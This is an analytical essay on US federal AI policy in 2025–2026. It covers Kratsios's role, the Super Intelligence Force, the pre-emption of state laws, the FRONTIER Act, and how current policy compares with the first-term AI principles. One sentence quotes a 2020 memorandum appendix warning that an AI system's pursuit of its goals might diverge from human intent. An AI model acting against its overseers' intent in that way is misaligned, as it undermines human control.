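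- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing

The group reports to Trump and Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. Neither Kratsios nor Klein appears in these accounts. The Associated Press wrote that the members "include" the people it named, so the list may be incomplete, but the White House evidently did not consider its science adviser one of the leaders worth announcing. The omission is more striking because Michael, who is on the list, runs the Pentagon research office that Kratsios led temporarily in 2020.

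The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It is legally weaker than OSTP, which has duties that Congress assigned. Its influence comes from its direct access to the president and from its members, several of whom run agencies with money or enforcement powers. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to develop recommendations.

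Clayton's authority goes well beyond the Force. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that he would also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. On 23 November, Clayton was given another job, running the White House cyber office temporarily while Kirsten Davies sought Senate confirmation as national cyber director, according to DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026). Davies had entered the administration as the Pentagon's chief information officer, in the same batch of confirmations as Klein. Clayton thus oversees the intelligence agencies and leads White House work on both AI and cybersecurity. It is unclear how much time he can give to each.

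The CTO office alumni kept their titles through these changes. Kratsios was still OSTP director in November 2026, and nothing in OSTP's announcements up to early December indicated a change in its leadership.

### Whether the alumni have been moved aside

Kratsios has arguably lost ground on AI. He co-led the Action Plan in 2025, and in January 2026 he was still explaining all of the president's AI policy to Congress. By October another official had the White House AI portfolio, including domestic technology policy, which has always been close to the core of the CTO's office's work. Kupor, rather than Kratsios, was giving interviews about what federal AI rules might look like.

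But Kratsios seems to have had little authority over advanced models to lose. The Action Plan had already left model testing to the Commerce Department, which still manages the reviews. Reviewing new models before release became a major White House concern only in 2026, and Trump gave that work to people with more authority over agencies and companies rather than to Kratsios.

Kratsios's recent work also shows that he has kept his influence mainly outside AI. Of the ten latest items on OSTP's list in early December, only the one about the Genesis Mission mentioned AI in its title. The others concerned scientific research, nuclear energy, national medals and agreements with foreign governments, though some of the technology agreements may deal with AI under broader headings. Among them were a July report with recommendations for renewing American science and an October package that the White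 House called the most ambitious set of science initiatives this century. Kratsios gave the *New York Times* a long interview on the subject that month. In a critical response, *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, Donovan (2026) summarized Kratsios's argument as being that science is slowing down, that private companies should play a larger part, and that researchers must adapt to AI to stay relevant. Donovan considered the evidence for a slowdown relatively weak.

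Kratsios shares AI policy with both security officials and others. Ferguson's agency protects consumers and competition, Kupor's manages federal employment, and Bessent runs the Treasury. Among the security officials, Clayton spent most of his career in financial law. Kratsios has also taken some part in security questions. A photograph published with Donovan's article shows him at the United Nations on 23 September 2026 for a Security Council meeting on AI and international security.

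The better explanation is that Trump has divided the work according to what each job can deliver. The Genesis Mission needs someone to coordinate research agencies, which is OSTP's statutory purpose. A small advisory office has little to offer in decisions about advanced models, which involve bargaining with powerful companies and settling arguments between cabinet members. The alumni keep real authority over the use of AI in science, but they have no visible leading role in deciding how the government oversees the strongest models.

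The Force's recommendations may still reflect Kratsios's views. Kupor told Curi that one possible outcome was to divide AI regulation among federal agencies, and he warned against fixed rules that new technology would soon make obsolete. A year earlier, Kratsios had urged the Senate to leave AI rules to existing regulators.

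## Current policy compared with the 2019–2021 principles

Kratsios's preference for existing regulators dates from Trump's first term, when the administration issued or endorsed four sets of AI principles. Of the six subjects on which those principles can be compared with current policy, policy has changed least on the government's own use of AI and most on discrimination.

### The first-term texts

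Trump began the American AI Initiative in February 2019 with Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2019). The order lists five goals: research breakthroughs, technical standards and fewer barriers to using AI, worker training, public trust with protection for civil liberties, and an international environment that favors American AI. Trump also told the budget office to write guidance for regulators. At the time, Kratsios led the technology staff at OSTP, where Parker was assistant director for AI. Klein has described himself as a lead author of the order.

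In May 2019, the United States, the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and six more countries adopted the OECD's AI principles. The principles, which are not binding, call for AI that benefits people broadly, respects human rights and fairness, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it. Kratsios spoke for the United States at the Paris meeting and supported the principles.

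The guidance for regulators, memorandum M-21-06, came out in November 2020. Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, gave agencies ten principles to weigh before regulating private uses of AI:

- public trust
- public participation
- scientific integrity
- risk assessment
- benefits and costs
- flexibility
- fairness and non-discrimination
- disclosure and transparency
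- safety and security
- coordination between agencies

The budget office prepared the memorandum in coordination with OSTP under Russell Vought, who returned as budget director in 2025. Kratsios had presented a draft to the public in January 2020. Agencies' plans for following the memorandum were due in May 2021, four months after Trump left office, so his first administration never had to enforce it.

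In December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, which set nine principles for civilian agencies' own use of AI. Agencies' AI must, for example, be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable to the relevant experts and regularly monitored. The order also required agencies to publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. OSTP announced it while Parker was deputy CTO and Kratsios was also running the Pentagon's research office. Documents like these do not list their drafters, so a particular principle can rarely be attributed to either of them.

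### Regulation and precaution

In M-21-06, Vought told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". He told them to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace, and to consider waivers, pilot programs and voluntary standards instead of new rules.

The White House took much the same position as in Trump's first term in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026. It asked Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to regulate AI. It also wanted "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules.

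The 2020 approach was arguably more balanced. Vought recommended stricter treatment for riskier uses and thought rules that reduced accidents could help the industry by building trust. An appendix warned that an AI system's pursuit of its goals might "diverge from the underlying or original human intent". By contrast, Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, found nothing in the 2026 framework to protect adults' privacy and no proposal for verifying whether content comes from AI. The earlier memorandum's balance is easy to exaggerate, however. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a commentary on the memorandum's final version, called it reasoned and nuanced but raised concerns about its long-term effect on regulation.

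A stronger objection is that the technology has changed. Vought limited the 2020 guidance mainly to "narrow" AI, systems that perform specialized tasks, so his warning against precaution was not a judgment about general-purpose models that can write software or find security flaws. The administration partly accepted that such models need different treatment by setting up voluntary reviews of the most advanced ones in June 2026. But developers can decline these reviews, so even this step fits the first term's preference for avoiding mandates.

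### State laws

M-21-06 has only a short passage on the states. Vought wrote that agencies "may use their authority" against inconsistent, burdensome and duplicative state laws that prevent a national market from emerging. This permission applied only "in some circumstances" and gave agencies no new powers. They were to consider not regulating at all where a uniform national standard for a specific aspect of AI was not essential. An agency would normally override a state law by issuing a federal rule on the same subject, so companies would still have a rule to follow.

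Trump went much further in December 2025. In an order published in the Federal Register, he wrote that a national framework "must forbid" state laws that conflict with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" standard. In addition to lawsuits against states, he directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and cut off the states that have them from some of the remaining money in a federal broadband program. He told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override state requirements.

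A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so the most important part of the order was its request that Kratsios and Sacks draft legislation. Trump told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or states' own use of AI. The result was the March 2026 framework, which DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) attributes to the two men. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes the framework, which is not a bill, as a non-binding list that gives no orders to federal agencies.

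The framework would stop states from regulating in three ways, and Kraus worked out which existing laws each would probably affect:

- **Regulating AI development.** The likeliest target is the part of California's Senate Bill 53 that makes large developers publish and follow plans for managing risk. The law's requirement to report safety incidents might survive, because it also concerns models already in use.
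- **Penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.** Colorado's AI Act, for example, gives developers a duty to protect consumers from discrimination when businesses use their systems for important decisions.
- **Unduly burdening uses of AI that would be lawful without AI.** This could affect another part of the Colorado act, which requires businesses to assess the impact of AI they use in areas such as hiring and lending.

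Kratsios read the third category broadly, suggesting in an interview Kraus cites that it would cover state laws "banning particular verticals", meaning whole fields of work. He was responding to a New York bill on chatbots that give advice reserved for licensed professionals. Kraus noted that Nevada and Illinois already apply their bans on unlicensed therapy to chatbots.

Kratsios and Sacks may also have protected fewer state laws than Trump told them to. His order exempted state AI laws on child safety. The framework exempts "laws of general applicability", including laws to protect children. Kraus pointed out that lawyers sometimes use that phrase for laws that do not single out a particular field. On that reading, a general ban on child sexual abuse material would be exempt, but a law written specifically for children's chatbots might not be.

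The current policy goes further than the 2020 policy. Both reflect concern about a fragmented national market, but Vought let agencies deal with particular conflicts with state law, while the framework calls for Congress to bar states from regulating AI development altogether.

The best argument for calling it continuity is that the administration could be applying Vought's old test to new circumstances. States had passed few AI laws in 2020. They have since passed many, and the most capable models raise national security questions that 50 legislatures are poorly placed to settle. A uniform standard may therefore now be essential, which is the exception Vought had in mind. But this argument depends on having a federal standard to replace the state ones. The framework makes specific proposals on child safety, electricity costs and other subjects, but on the development of advanced models it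 offers little beyond more expertise for national security agencies.

Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to add one to the annual defense bill. That November, the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published a letter to congressional leaders opposing the attempt. Congress left the moratorium out of the defense bill.

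The main proposals since the framework have combined pre-emption with new duties for developers. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that within two weeks more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the override.

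Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still pre-empted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would override state laws, but would also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

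*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The bills suggest that any national standard Congress passes will be more demanding than the one Kratsios and Sacks proposed.

### Fairness and discrimination

The administration has also moved far from its earlier position on discrimination. In 2020 Vought told regulators to consider "issues of fairness and non-discrimination with respect to outcomes and decisions" that AI produces. He recognized that AI could reduce human prejudice but also introduce its own bias. In the December 2025 order, by contrast, Trump was mainly concerned that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

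In 2020 the federal government considered discriminatory results a possible reason to regulate AI, but by 2025 it treated a state's attempt to prevent them as a reason to override the state's law. The AI Action Plan's instruction to remove references to diversity from the government's voluntary guide to AI risk reflects the same change.

Defenders can reply that Vought told agencies to act "in accordance with law", that anti-discrimination statutes still apply to decisions made with AI, and that Trump objects only to laws that distort accurate results. The reply has some force, because Colorado requires procedures for decisions made with AI that it does not require for the same decisions made without it. But the 2020 guidance, M-21-06, covered AI's "outcomes" and did not limit agencies' concern to intentional discrimination. A hiring system can be accurate by its own measure and still reject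 one group far more often for reasons unrelated to the job. M-21-06 would have required a regulator to consider that problem, while the 2026 framework has no proposal for dealing with it.

### The government's own use of AI

The administration has kept stronger protections inside the government, including some that resemble Colorado's. In April 2025 the budget office replaced Biden's rules on agencies' use of AI with a new memorandum, M-25-21. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it and assess its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. If they cannot reduce the risks enough, they must stop using it.

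Vought told agencies to keep their AI "trustworthy, secure, and accountable, in accordance with Executive Order 13960", which dates from Trump's first term, and he kept the inventories. In a footnote he also referred them to M-21-06 for guidance on regulating private uses of AI, so the administration still treated the 2020 principles as current. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traced early expectations for trustworthy federal AI to the two first-term orders.

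Former CTO office staff were involved in revising the memorandum. The White House (2025) announced that the budget office had revised it and a companion memorandum on buying AI in coordination with the science adviser and OSTP. Parker said the new guidance would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions".

Much of the current policy comes from the Biden administration rather than Trump's first term. Executive Order 13960 had broad principles and inventories but no special category for high-impact systems. Biden's budget office introduced chief AI officers across the agencies and minimum safeguards for AI that affects rights or safety, and Vought kept both in simplified form. He also exempted small pilot programs and let chief AI officers waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Even so, the 2020 order's nine principles remain in force,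 and agencies now have more detailed instructions for following them than in the first term.

### International cooperation

The first-term officials wanted other countries to buy American AI, but they also wanted common principles. Trump called in 2019 for more collaboration with "foreign partners and allies", and in 2020 Vought urged agencies to promote "compatible regulatory approaches" abroad. The main result was the OECD principles. The United States initially stayed out of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts, but joined in 2020. Kratsios presented membership as a way for democracies to counter China's influence.

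He has been much more hostile to international bodies in his recent speeches. In September 2025 he told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by such bodies to impose central control over AI. He rejected global AI governance again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he also promoted American AI exports.

These positions are partly compatible. The OECD principles are voluntary and give no international body power over American companies, so Kratsios could support them in 2019 and oppose a global regulator now. Proposals for international control of AI are also more serious than they were in 2019, and a speech against them is weak evidence of opposition to ordinary cooperation. OSTP still negotiates technology agreements with individual countries, including one with Finland.

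But the administration has objected to a voluntary agreement as well as to binding control. In February 2025, before the Senate confirmed Kratsios, the United States refused to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, where he had welcomed the OECD principles six years earlier. Policy has partly reversed. The administration still wants allies and foreign customers, but it is much less interested in agreeing with other governments on how to govern AI.

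### Research money

In Executive Order 13859, Trump told research agencies to treat AI as a priority and to budget an "appropriate" amount for it, without naming a figure. His February 2020 budget proposed doubling non-defense spending on AI research within two years, to almost $2 billion. Kratsios promoted the pledge. The same budget would have cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university AI research, by about 6 percent. Congress increased the foundation's funding instead.

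The second administration has repeated the pattern with far larger proposed cuts. Its 2026 budget request protected AI and quantum research, as Kratsios told senators, but would have reduced the NSF's funding from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress again refused, and in January 2026 it gave the foundation about $8.75 billion, a cut of around 3 percent.

For AI alone, this is continuity, and the billions for the Genesis Mission may be a bigger commitment than the first term's. But AI research is hard to separate from the rest of science because it depends on mathematicians, statisticians and graduate students whose grants often do not mention AI. Trump's 2019 order also promised to train the next generation of AI researchers, and a cut of more than half would probably have damaged that training even with the AI programs intact. For research funding as a whole, the 2026 request was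 a much more severe version of the first term's policy, and Congress kept most of the money in place.
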